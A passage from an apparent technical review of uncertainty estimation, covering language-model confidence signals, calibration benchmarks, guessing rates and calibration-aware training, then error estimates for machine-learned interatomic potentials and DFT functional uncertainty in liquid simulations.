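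If all ten answers name the same wrong enzyme, they form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is H = −ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Repeated runs of one model use the same weights, so they can repeat the same error. Ensembles have the same weakness when their members share an error.

The grouping can also go wrong by separating answers that may both be true. For example, "It blocks COX-1 and COX-2" implies "it blocks COX-1", but the reverse does not hold, so the two answers go into different groups.

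Kang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about one answer to it. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the question, so all three enzymes in the example get the same value, 0.90 nats. Someone judging a particular answer learns more from its group's share of the sampled answers, which is 0.6 for the first enzyme and 0.1 for the third.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks. Two methods based on agreement, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Deg is the average dissimilarity between pairs of answers. If pairs in the same group have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0, the 6/3/1 split gives 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. EigV is roughly the number of distinct meanings, which is 3 here,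 but it can be fractional when similarities fall between 0 and 1.

The best method still varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering. Larger models tended to get lower uncertainty scores. A laboratory should recheck a cutoff chosen for one model before using it with a larger one, because more answers will pass and the error rate may not have fallen to match.

### Verbalized confidence and internal activations

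Verbalized confidence is the easiest estimate to obtain. The user asks in the prompt for the probability that the answer is right, which works with any model that follows instructions. But the model generates this number as text, so the number depends on how the user phrases the request and on what the developer rewarded in training.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it produces an answer, and predicts whether the answer is right. Liang and colleagues argue that probes should do well because the network computes its token probabilities from the activations, and the meaning of an answer depends on the tokens chosen. Each later stage can therefore lose information but not add any. In their example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, was given a mathematics question. Its sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so semantic entropy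 was low, but its activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

One question to one small model is only an illustration. The extra information also helps only if the probe can find the useful pattern among thousands of numbers. The probe learns to do this from questions with known answers, so its output on a new subject is an extrapolation, like any other predicted error.

The four signals need different kinds of access:

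| Signal | Access needed | Runs of the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | 1 | Length and wording |
| Agreement among answers | Text only | Often about 10 | Errors that the model repeats |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | 1 | Depends on the prompt and on training |
| Probe on activations | Weights, plus labelled answers | 1, after training the probe | New kinds of question |

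Some methods combine sampling with token probabilities. The original semantic entropy weights each sampled answer by its token probabilities, so the provider must supply those probabilities, whereas the counting version above needs only the text.

### Different signals on the same text

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) checked whether different confidence signals agree. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, and computed three confidence scores from 0 to 1 for the same chains. The first combined activations with token probabilities, and the second used token probabilities alone. For the third, they kept the text up to a given step, generated ten new continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original step.

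The table shows averages for two models on olympiad mathematics (AIME) and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions.

| Model and test | Correct answers | Activations | Token probabilities | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 62.8% | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 6.3% | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.653 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 86.9% | 0.885 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
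| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11.2% | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |

On HLE, token probabilities gave the highest of the three scores for one model and the lowest for the other. Accuracy was more than 50 percentage points lower on the harder test than on the easier one, but no score fell by as much as 0.2. The scores describe single steps of the reasoning, and the second score's scale is arbitrary, so they were not meant to equal the share of correct answers. Anyone who read them that way would be badly misled on the harder questions, where a warning matters most.

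Gani and colleagues also used another language model to rate how confident each step sounded. Training a model to reason did not by itself make its wording match the internal signals more closely. Prompts that had made ordinary models' hedging reflect those signals better mostly failed on reasoning models. A long, careful-looking derivation is therefore poor evidence that the model's internal confidence was high.

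### ConfidenceBench

Most users see only text, so it matters how good verbalized confidence is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. They asked the models to choose one of four options and give a probability from 0 to 100 that the choice was right. The questions were split equally among spatial puzzles, multi-step calculations, recall of an exact word from a well-known text, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain street kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

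The probabilities were scored with the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% can expect 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367, mainly because it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% correct, but Claude Opus 4.6 was reported to be the best calibrated. This result is weaker than it sounds, because both models had a reported Brier score of 0.103. The Brier score, where zero is perfect, rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 answered fewer questions correctly, so its probabilities must have been better in some way to reach the same score. They may have been better calibrated or just better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they were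 still too low on all four kinds of question.

The five models that lost to random guessing are better evidence that accuracy and calibration differ, since several of them had reasonable accuracy.

Some scores also reflect company policy, because several OpenAI and older Gemini models often declined to quote from copyrighted books, and ConfidenceBench counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often, presumably because some wrong options were easy to rule out.

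A single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and a Brier score of 0.105. With 200 questions, the difference between 0.103 and 0.105 is far too small to be meaningful, and one person can't represent human calibration. All 15 models now have successors.

### Forecasting its own success on open problems

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, used questions that, unlike multiple-choice questions, had no known answers. On 12 August 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using calculus. The model had to include only conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to state a probability for each. It then worked on them until 1 September, using literature search, computation and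 several copies running in parallel.

Khaitan and colleagues removed eight problems that someone had already solved and five with faulty statements. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with proofs or counterexamples checked in the proof language Lean. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which would imply about 54 solutions.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
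| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351. Stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

The model's overconfidence is real even though it chose only problems it expected to solve, because selecting cases by forecast, unlike selecting them by outcome, does not make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident. The model also had far more time than one or two sessions, which should have made its forecasts look better. The study cannot show how the model behaves when it gives a problem a 5% or 20% chance.

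According to Khaitan and colleagues, many of the misses occurred because the model found a plausible way to reduce the problem to a simpler one and treated that as nearly a proof. The problem for which it stated 90% confidence reduced to a set of inequalities that remained unproved.

The probabilities were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with probabilities of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would benefit from starting with those 17.

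This AUROC is based on only nine successes, though. Its standard error is about 0.10 by a common approximation, so the true value could be only slightly better than chance. Some of the successes were also linked, since one argument settled two problems and another settled three. The model also had no fixed budget per problem, and if it worked longer on problems it had rated highly, that would have improved the ranking.

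Developers could use held-out results like these to correct a stated 80% to something closer to 35%, as they do with other uncertainty estimates. The corrected figures would hold only for similar problems and the same model, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions from fields such as health, law, science and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines what it calls the hallucination rate, referred to here as the guessing rate:

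guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Rates differ greatly between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November, both at maximum reasoning effort. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Carbon, in late October. Carbon's rate was only 4% at medium effort, so the settings also matter.

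A high guessing rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers are less reliable, because the rate leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its guessing rate is 12/20, or 60%. Model B answers 50 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, for a rate of 20%. Yet 13% of A's answers are wrong, compared with 17% of B's.

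Model A resembles Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, which got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). It therefore got about 12% wrong, which implies a guessing rate of more than half. When it lacks the right answer, it is more likely to give a wrong one than to abstain.

Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on what an error costs. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns nothing, a model with a chance p of being right gains by answering when

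p > k / (1 + k)

The net score uses k = 1, so a model gains on average from any guess with a better than even chance of being right. A clinic that wants to see only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right needs k = 9. With k = 9, model A would score 80 − 108 = −28 and model B 50 − 90 = −40, both below the 0 that a model would score by declining every question.

Guessing rates can change quickly. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, with only a modest increase in accuracy. This suggests that the rate depends heavily on training. Both figures come from the older version of the test, so they are not directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

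### Why training affects stated confidence

Developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, then k = 0 and guessing always has a higher expected reward than not answering. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so training provides no incentive for it to be accurate.

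A developer can include the confidence in the reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied several rewards of this kind, including one called RLCR, which subtracts the Brier score:

R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence gets a reward of −0.90, while the same answer given with 20% confidence gets −0.04. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model can't increase its average reward by choosing an answer it rates as wrong and stating 0% confidence.

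In practice, training doesn't easily reach this optimum, because the model can learn only from confidence values that it generates. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three small open models before this training. The stated confidence was below 50% in fewer than 5% of the responses, even though many of the answers were wrong.

They prove that the push towards or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it:

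push on value i = π_i (u_i − ū)

π_i is the probability of stating value i, u_i is the average reward for doing so, and ū is the average reward over all values. Suppose the true chance of being right is 30%, and the model states 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other one. The average rewards from the Brier term are −0.63 and −0.21, so the push towards 30% is 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

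Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds an initial training stage that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. For each question, they sample 50 answers and compute q, the share that is correct. The target confidence is halfway between q and 1 for a correct answer, and halfway between q and 0 for a wrong one. If 20 of the 50 are correct, q is 0.4, so correct answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, and the average target over all 50 is 0.4. The model learns confidence from all the answers but learns to imitate the reasoning only from the correct ones. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, CalibSFT draws equal numbers of training examples for each target value.

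### Do the gains survive a change of subject?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on mathematics, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight other sets, mostly general knowledge and reading questions. In the table, ECE stands for expected calibration error.

| Training | Correct, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Correct, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
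| None | 59.3% | 34.4% | 0.72 | 45.4% | 46.9% | 0.66 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.2% | 31.5% | 0.73 | 43.9% | 51.5% | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 14.5% | 0.82 | 44.0% | 31.2% | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 8.6% | 0.86 | 45.7% | 18.2% | 0.71 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model better at mathematics but slightly less accurate and more overconfident on other subjects. The Brier-based reward more than halved the calibration error in mathematics without reducing accuracy. It also helped on other subjects, and adding CalibSFT helped further.

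Much of the gain therefore carries over to other subjects, but not all of it. Even the best version in the table has a calibration error of 18% outside mathematics, about twice its error within it. Results were similar for four other rewards, which all had errors of 17–19% on the other subjects after CalibSFT, compared with 24–48% without it. The ranking of answers improved much less, from an AUROC of 0.66 for the untrained model to 0.71. This suggests that much of the improvement in calibration came from lowering confidence in general, not from recognizing particular errors.

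CalibSFT without the later reinforcement learning is a clearer example. It cut the calibration error on other subjects from 46.9% to 25.5%, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The stated confidence was closer to the actual accuracy on average but less useful for identifying which answers to distrust.

Even within mathematics, a model's confidence can fall much less than its accuracy as questions get harder. After RLCR alone, the model's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of questions than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. A user who moved from textbook exercises to research problems would get many more wrong answers, given with nearly the same confidence.

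Other evidence also suggests that calibration depends on the subject. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on three sets of questions and found worse calibration on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. They suggest that difficulty, ambiguity and distribution shift contribute. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Testoni and Calixto in which calibration varied significantly between domains.

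Reasoning before answering seems to improve calibration, unlike training that rewards only the final result. Abbasli and colleagues found that models that reasoned step by step tended to be better calibrated. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was 0.121 at high effort.

Wang and colleagues studied small open models, and the companies that make the largest ones publish little about how they train their models to express confidence. A hospital or laboratory therefore has to check a model's stated confidence on its own questions and repeat the check whenever the provider changes the model.

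## Atomic simulation of unfamiliar materials as a test

Interatomic potentials allow a stricter test of uncertainty estimates than most foundation models do. For nearly any arrangement of atoms, however unusual, a researcher can measure the potential's error by running the quantum-mechanical calculation it approximates. Some materials also have laboratory measurements for comparison.

### What a potential does in a simulation

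A universal interatomic potential takes the elements and positions of a group of atoms and outputs their energy V. The force on atom i is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom's position r_i changes:

F_i = −∂V/∂r_i

A molecular dynamics simulation uses these forces to move every atom over a short time step, typically a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). It then recalculates the forces and repeats, often 100,000 times or more. Researchers average a property, such as density, over the steps.

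The potential is trained on results from density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for calculating how electrons bind atoms together. MACE-MP-0b, a version of the universal potential MACE-MP-0, was trained on about 146,000 crystal structures. A melting metal or a spreading crack contains atomic arrangements that are rare or absent in such data.

The potential's own errors can also push a simulation towards unfamiliar arrangements. At temperature T, an arrangement with energy V appears with a frequency proportional to

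exp(−V / kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 eV. If the potential makes the energy of some distorted arrangement 0.26 eV too low, that arrangement appears about 20,000 times too often. A long simulation therefore tends to end up where the potential wrongly predicts a low energy, and a test on held-out crystals may include no such arrangements. Tan, Urata and colleagues, in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, describe the two usual results: unphysical structures that disrupt the simulation, and averages that look normal but are biased.

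### Error estimates for pretrained potentials

Bilbrey, Firoz and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potential Foundation Models*, added two uncertainty estimates to MACE-MP-0. To estimate uncertainty about the model, they retrained only the output layers of several copies and measured how much the copies disagreed. To estimate scatter in the training data, they changed the output layer to predict an upper and a lower quantile.

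If similar training structures have scattered energies, the quantiles will be far apart even though the copies agree. On an unfamiliar structure, the copies may disagree while the quantiles stay close together. In PNNL's *It's Time to Get Comfortable with Uncertainty in AI Model Training* (2025), Bilbrey recommends looking at both the quantiles and the disagreement among copies. In *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025), Liu, Wei and colleagues write that the output-layer ensemble in this work catches some unfamiliar structures but systematically underestimates their errors, and that the quantiles are of limited use for detecting such structures.

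The eight-head committee that Beck and colleagues attached to MACE-MP-0b took 37 hours to train on one GPU, whereas the original model took 2,600 GPU-hours on an older type of GPU. The heads added less than 0.2% to the model's size. Beck and colleagues chose the training data by repeatedly adding the 100 structures on which the heads' predictions differed most, until they had 8,000. Fine-tuning several complete copies of the model instead, with the same data and computing budget, roughly quadrupled the prediction error.

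On 20,000 structures from Open Materials 2024 (OMat24), a large DFT database, the heads' disagreement about forces correlated reasonably well with the actual error, though less closely than in small models built for one material. The heads occasionally agreed on a badly wrong force. Beck and colleagues left out 764 force components and 18 energies for which the original model's error was extremely large, because these cases would have dominated the correlation. They make up only 0.019% of the test data, but they are the failures that are most important for a warning signal to catch.

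Errors in energies were harder to predict than errors in forces. In a smaller model of ten organic molecules, the correlation between disagreement and energy error was only 0.37, and a committee of fully independent networks did no better.

Liu and colleagues avoid training altogether by comparing potentials that other groups have already published. Their metric for one arrangement of atoms is

U = √(Σ w_k d_k²)

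where d_k is the largest difference, over all the atoms, between the force from model k and the average force from all the models. The weights w_k add up to one and are larger for models with smaller typical errors. If three equally weighted models have largest differences of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 eV/Å, U is about 0.24 eV/Å.

With eleven models, U had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the force error on more than a million OMat24 test structures. Liu and colleagues chose the weights and the number of models using this test set, so their results on other collections are better evidence. On those collections, the correlation was highest for metals and alloys (0.92), followed by inorganic compounds (0.88) and a mixed group that included battery materials and porous frameworks (0.82). Keeping only structures with U below 1 eV/Å reduced the typical force error to 0.1 eV/Å or less for most collections.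 Carbon was an exception because its errors followed U less closely.

Orb, another universal potential, has an output trained to predict its own error. Its rank correlation on OMat24 was also 0.87, but actual errors at the same confidence level could differ by a factor of 100. Some structures with moderate confidence had errors above 10 eV/Å. A rank correlation over a million structures is a poor guide to how well a method catches the worst failures.

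Liu and colleagues also used U to choose which structures to calculate with DFT when training a small, fast potential for tungsten. The training set had 1,139 structures, some with atoms forced extremely close together. Running DFT only where U exceeded 1 eV/Å, about 4% of the data, cut the force error in the training labels from more than 10 eV/Å to about 0.1 eV/Å. The resulting potential predicted the spacing of tungsten atoms to within 0.1%, but its errors for some elastic properties approached 10%. Predicting stiffness would therefore require a stricter cutoff than predicting spacing.

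Ensembles of similar models can do much worse. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained four copies of AIMNet2, a potential for molecules, and tested them on 3.76 million held-out molecules. The rank correlation between the spread of the four copies' predictions and the energy error was 0.229. U probably did better partly because Liu and colleagues' eleven models differ in design, while the four copies share both design and training data. Liu and colleagues' test structures were also much easier to rank, because their errors ranged over several powers of ten.

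Mehdi and colleagues propose PROBE, a small classifier that reads the potential's internal features and estimates the probability that an energy error is below 1.64 kcal/mol. It classified 71.6% of the molecules correctly, and 93.2% of the 24% for which it was at least 90% confident. The ensemble, when predictions with below-median spread were labeled reliable and the rest unreliable, classified 57.6% correctly. Labeling every prediction reliable would have been correct for 60%.

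That comparison puts the ensemble at a disadvantage. A median split labels half the molecules unreliable when only 40% were, so even a perfect ranking would be right only 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. The ensemble's spread therefore carried a little information. PROBE's result is for held-out molecules and may not hold for a new kind of chemistry.

| Method | Test | Agreement with actual error | Extra cost |
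|---|---|---|---|
| Eight heads on MACE-MP-0b | 20,000 OMat24 structures | Reasonable for forces, with some confident errors | 37 processor-hours of training; extra computation to get the spread in forces |
| Four copies of AIMNet2 | 3.76 million molecules | Rank correlation 0.23 (energy) | Three more full trainings; four runs per prediction |
| PROBE on AIMNet2 | The same molecules | 72% classified correctly | Training a small classifier; under 1% per run |
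| U from eleven existing potentials | Over a million OMat24 structures | Rank correlation 0.87 (force) | No training; eleven runs per prediction |
| Orb's confidence output | The same structures | Rank correlation 0.87 (force) | One run |

Eleven runs take very little time compared with a DFT calculation, so U is quick to compute when screening structures. But checking U at every step of a long simulation would take about eleven times as much compute as running the simulation without it.

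### The carbon study

None of these tests moves steadily away from the training data to see whether the spread keeps growing. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, did this for carbon. Their training set had 4,344 structures of diamond, graphite, and single and double sheets of graphene, mostly snapshots from simulations at 300 to 900 K. They built four ensembles of 100 models each:

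- For the bootstrap ensemble, they trained each network on a random resample of the structures.
- For the dropout ensemble, they took one trained network and switched off a different random 10% of its units for each member.
- For the random-initialization ensemble, they started each network from different weights.
- For the snapshot ensemble, they saved one network every 100 passes through the data, late in its training.

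On held-out structures of the same kinds, all four methods were accurate, with force errors of 3.4 to 5.6 meV/Å. The bootstrap's spread correlated most strongly with the error but was often too small, especially for forces. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicate snapshots in the data, which make one resample much like another. Dropout's spread had the next strongest correlation and was at least about as large as the error. The snapshot ensemble performed almost the same as random initialization and needed one training run instead of 100. On these results alone, a developer could reasonably have used any of the four.

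The harder test was the cold curve, which is the energy per atom at absolute zero as the crystal is stretched or compressed. Kurniawan and colleagues changed the spacing between atoms by up to 10% in each direction and compared the ensembles' predictions with DFT. For graphene and graphite, the DFT energies near the normal spacing fell within one standard deviation of the ensemble mean. Farther from the normal spacing, the error in the ensemble mean grew faster than the ensemble's spread.

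The predictions for diamond were badly wrong. The crystal's energy should rise as it is stretched, but the predicted curve flattened, and most DFT values lay outside the one-standard-deviation band. A perfectly calibrated band of that width would miss only about a third of them. Although the training set included 759 diamond structures, the atomic surroundings along the cold curve barely overlapped with those in the training data.

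As the crystals moved away from familiar spacings, the spread rose slightly and then levelled off or shrank, while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ensembles and all three forms of carbon, although for graphene and graphite it appeared only when the changes in spacing reached 20%. Under strong compression, a user might have taken the falling spread as a sign that the model was again handling familiar structures.

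Kurniawan and colleagues also calculated phonon frequencies, the frequencies at which a crystal's atoms vibrate. These depend on the second derivatives of the energy, so they are sensitive to small bumps in the energy surface. For graphene and graphite, most predicted frequencies were correct to within the stated uncertainty. For diamond, the high frequencies were too low and some of the low ones were noisy. The uncertainty bands for diamond were wide but still missed the true values.

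One possible cause is the networks' activation function, which keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. Far from the training data, the units can get stuck at these limits. The networks then stop responding to further compression, so their disagreement stops growing while the real energy continues to rise. The units were at their limits in strongly compressed graphene, but they were also there near the normal spacing, where the predictions were accurate, so this can't be the whole explanation.

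Raising the dropout rate widened the bands for stretched diamond but barely changed the error or the spread for compressed diamond. At a rate of 80%, the networks could no longer learn and predicted nearly flat energy curves.

### Does the result carry over to foundation models?

These networks were small, with three layers of 128 units, and were trained on one element. OMat24 has more than 100 million structures from across the periodic table, so fewer arrangements should be as unfamiliar to a potential trained on it as compressed graphene was to these networks.

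When a large pretrained model does meet an unfamiliar material, its size alone may not help. Kurniawan and colleagues repeated the test with SchNet, a graph network closer in design to current potentials. It was also overconfident, and in some cases the spread of its predictions levelled off. But they trained it on the same carbon structures, so the test shows the effect of changing the design and doesn't show whether broader training data would help.

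Some evidence comes from foundation models themselves. Beck and colleagues found confident errors in MACE-MP-0b. Mehdi and colleagues cite work by Perez and others on tungsten defects, in which disagreement within an ensemble based on MACE-MPA-0, a related universal potential, did not reveal errors caused by the model's inability to fit the reference data. By contrast, disagreement among Liu and colleagues' eleven potentials tracked the error in tungsten, with few exceptions, even when atoms were forced almost on top of each other. Models with different designs are less likely to fail in the same way.

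The carbon result therefore seems most relevant to ensembles whose members share a design, a training set or a backbone, which includes most ensembles that need little compute. One could test this directly by calculating the same cold curves, out to 20% compression, with a multi-head committee on a foundation model.

### Plentiful and scarce data

A material can also be represented in the training data by only a few examples. Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, comparing ensembles with methods that need only one run. They screened 16,250 small networks to find good settings for each of five methods: an ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network, and two kinds of network that output a mean and a variance in a single run, one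 predicting a single normal distribution and the other a mixture of several.

The researchers used separate datasets for six elements, including copper and silicon, and a carbon dataset of 6,066 structures in 17 groups of very unequal size. Where data were plentiful, the single-run networks estimated force errors about as well as the ensemble or better, with roughly a tenth of the computation. In the small carbon groups, such as liquid carbon, the single-run networks greatly overestimated the error. The ensemble underestimated it in most groups, but usually by a smaller margin. Over the whole carbon dataset, the single-run networks' calibration error was three to five times the ensemble's.

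The measure itself slightly favours estimates that are too small. Wimer and colleagues compare each predicted standard deviation σ with the actual absolute error |e|:

calibration error = √(average of (σ − |e|)²)

For normally distributed errors, |e| averages about 0.8 standard deviations. The σ with the best score is therefore about 20% too small, and a correct σ looks like a mild overestimate. This means the ensemble's underestimation is somewhat worse than it appears, and the apparent mild overestimates from single-run networks on the six elements may be correct.

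Tan and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion on other materials. In their tests, a network that predicts its own variance worked only on familiar structures, and ensembles generalized better, but no method was best on every measure. The Bayesian network in Wimer and colleagues' test was not consistently better than the single-run networks, though it took much more computation to train and run. When a chemist is choosing where to run new DFT calculations, overestimating the uncertainty in a poorly covered region wastes some computing time, but underestimating it can leave the region poorly covered.

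### Errors in the reference calculations

All the errors so far are measured against DFT. *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* points out that uncertainty estimates for potentials are always relative to their reference method, so they leave out that method's own error, which here is the gap between DFT and physical reality.

DFT needs an approximate formula, called a functional, for part of the electrons' energy. Different functionals suit different materials. In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) trained five potentials, each on a different functional, and simulated liquid manganese with all of them. The predicted densities ranged from 5.3 to 8.3 g/cm³, while the measured density is 5.97 g/cm³.

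Their method, PET-UAFD, turns such differences into an error bar relative to experiment. It combines the five potentials V_i into one:

V = Σ w_i V_i, with Σ w_i = 1

The weights can be negative. Instead of fixing them, Kellner and colleagues fit a normal distribution over the weights, with mean w₀ and covariance K, by minimizing

Σ [(t_n − ȳ_n)² / σ_n² + log σ_n²]

Here t_n is a measured value, ȳ_n is the prediction with the mean weights, and σ_n² is the variance of the prediction as the weights vary. Developers train deep ensembles with the same logarithmic score, but here it compares the spread of the predictions with their errors against measurements, so it covers the functional's error as well as the network's. The measurements were the energies needed to break 222 molecules into atoms and, for 44 solids, the binding energy, the atomic spacing and the resistance to compression.

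The mean weights were 1.01 for r²SCAN-D3, a functional with a correction for weak long-range attraction, and between −0.08 and 0.12 for the other four. The best estimate is therefore almost the same as that of the r²SCAN-D3 potential alone, and the other potentials mainly provide the spread.

### Carrying uncertainty through a simulation

No simple formula converts force errors into the error in a density averaged over 100,000 steps. Treating the force errors at each step as independent would underestimate the density error, because independent errors mostly average out. If a potential makes the attraction between two atoms slightly too weak, it does so at every step, and running the simulation longer doesn't remove the error.

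Kellner and colleagues therefore keep one set of weights for an entire simulation. They run it once with the mean weights and four more times with the weights shifted by one standard deviation along each of the four independent directions in which they can vary. If z₀ is the density from the first run and z₁ to z₄ are the densities from the others, the variance is

σ² = Σ (z_α − z₀)²

For liquid gallium at 326 K, the first run gave 6.012 g/cm³ and the others gave 6.212, 5.917, 6.014 and 6.043. The differences from the first run are 0.200, −0.095, 0.002 and 0.031, so σ is 0.22. The measured density is 6.08.

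This takes five simulations, each of which runs five potentials at every step, or about 25 times the computation of an ordinary simulation. A cheaper version, PET-EXP, uses a single network with a shared backbone and a separate head for each functional, which brings the cost down to about five times. It then avoids the four extra simulations by estimating their results from the first:

z_α ≈ z₀ − Cov(z, V_α − V₀) / kT

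The covariance is taken over the arrangements from the first simulation. Suppose the shifted potential V_α gives denser arrangements a relatively lower energy than V₀ does, and the covariance is −0.002 eV·g/cm³. At 326 K, kT is 0.028 eV, so the estimated density rises by about 0.07 g/cm³.

The shortcut reproduced the full calculation almost perfectly for the structure of liquid gallium, the one case that Kellner and colleagues show in detail. It should be less reliable when the shifted potentials lead to very different arrangements of atoms, because the first simulation then contains few of those arrangements. Arsenic is a likely example. Shifting the weights in one direction lowered its density from 4.5 to 3.6 g/cm³, and the liquid flew apart with three of the original five potentials.

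### Results on 21 liquids

Kellner and colleagues tested PET-UAFD on 21 liquids, some at several temperatures. The test was demanding because the calibration data contained no liquids. The table shows some of the densities in g/cm³.

| Liquid | Measured | Predicted | Predicted standard deviation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium (326 K) | 6.08 | 6.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Water | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.16 | +0.17 |
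| Nickel | 7.72 | 8.16 | 0.25 | +0.44 |
| Manganese | 5.97 | 5.24 | 1.78 | −0.73 |
| Chromium | 6.27 | 4.83 | 1.64 | −1.44 |
| Gallium arsenide | 5.71 | 4.96 | 0.24 | −0.75 |

Combining the potentials gave a typical density error of 0.44 g/cm³, the same as the r²SCAN-D3 potential alone. But it added an error bar, which was large for manganese and chromium, where the functionals disagree and the predictions were poor.

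The error bars are somewhat too narrow overall. With arsenic excluded, as in Kellner and colleagues' comparison, 11 of the 24 densities were within one standard deviation of the measured value and 23 were within two. A normal distribution implies about 16 and 23. This is a good result for an estimate fitted to molecules and solids and then applied to liquids.

The exception was gallium arsenide, whose error was three times the predicted standard deviation. All five original potentials gave densities between 4.5 and 5.2 g/cm³, well below the measured 5.71. Reweighting the potentials with weights that sum to one can do little to correct an error they all share, and the spread of their predictions can't reveal it. The five functionals are closely related because Kellner and colleagues could use only those that already had large training datasets. The potentials also started from the same pretrained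 network and ignore direct interactions beyond 4.5 Å. Adding less closely related functionals would probably help more than adding more from the same family.

Measurements also have errors. Published densities for liquid vanadium differ by 0.2 g/cm³, more than PET-UAFD's predicted standard deviation of 0.13 g/cm³. For several liquids, including scandium and molten salt, the measured arrangement of atoms is doubtful, and Kellner and colleagues attribute some apparent failures to this. But they accept that the error bars for the structure of liquid titanium were probably too narrow. PET-UAFD doesn't yet account for experimental error.

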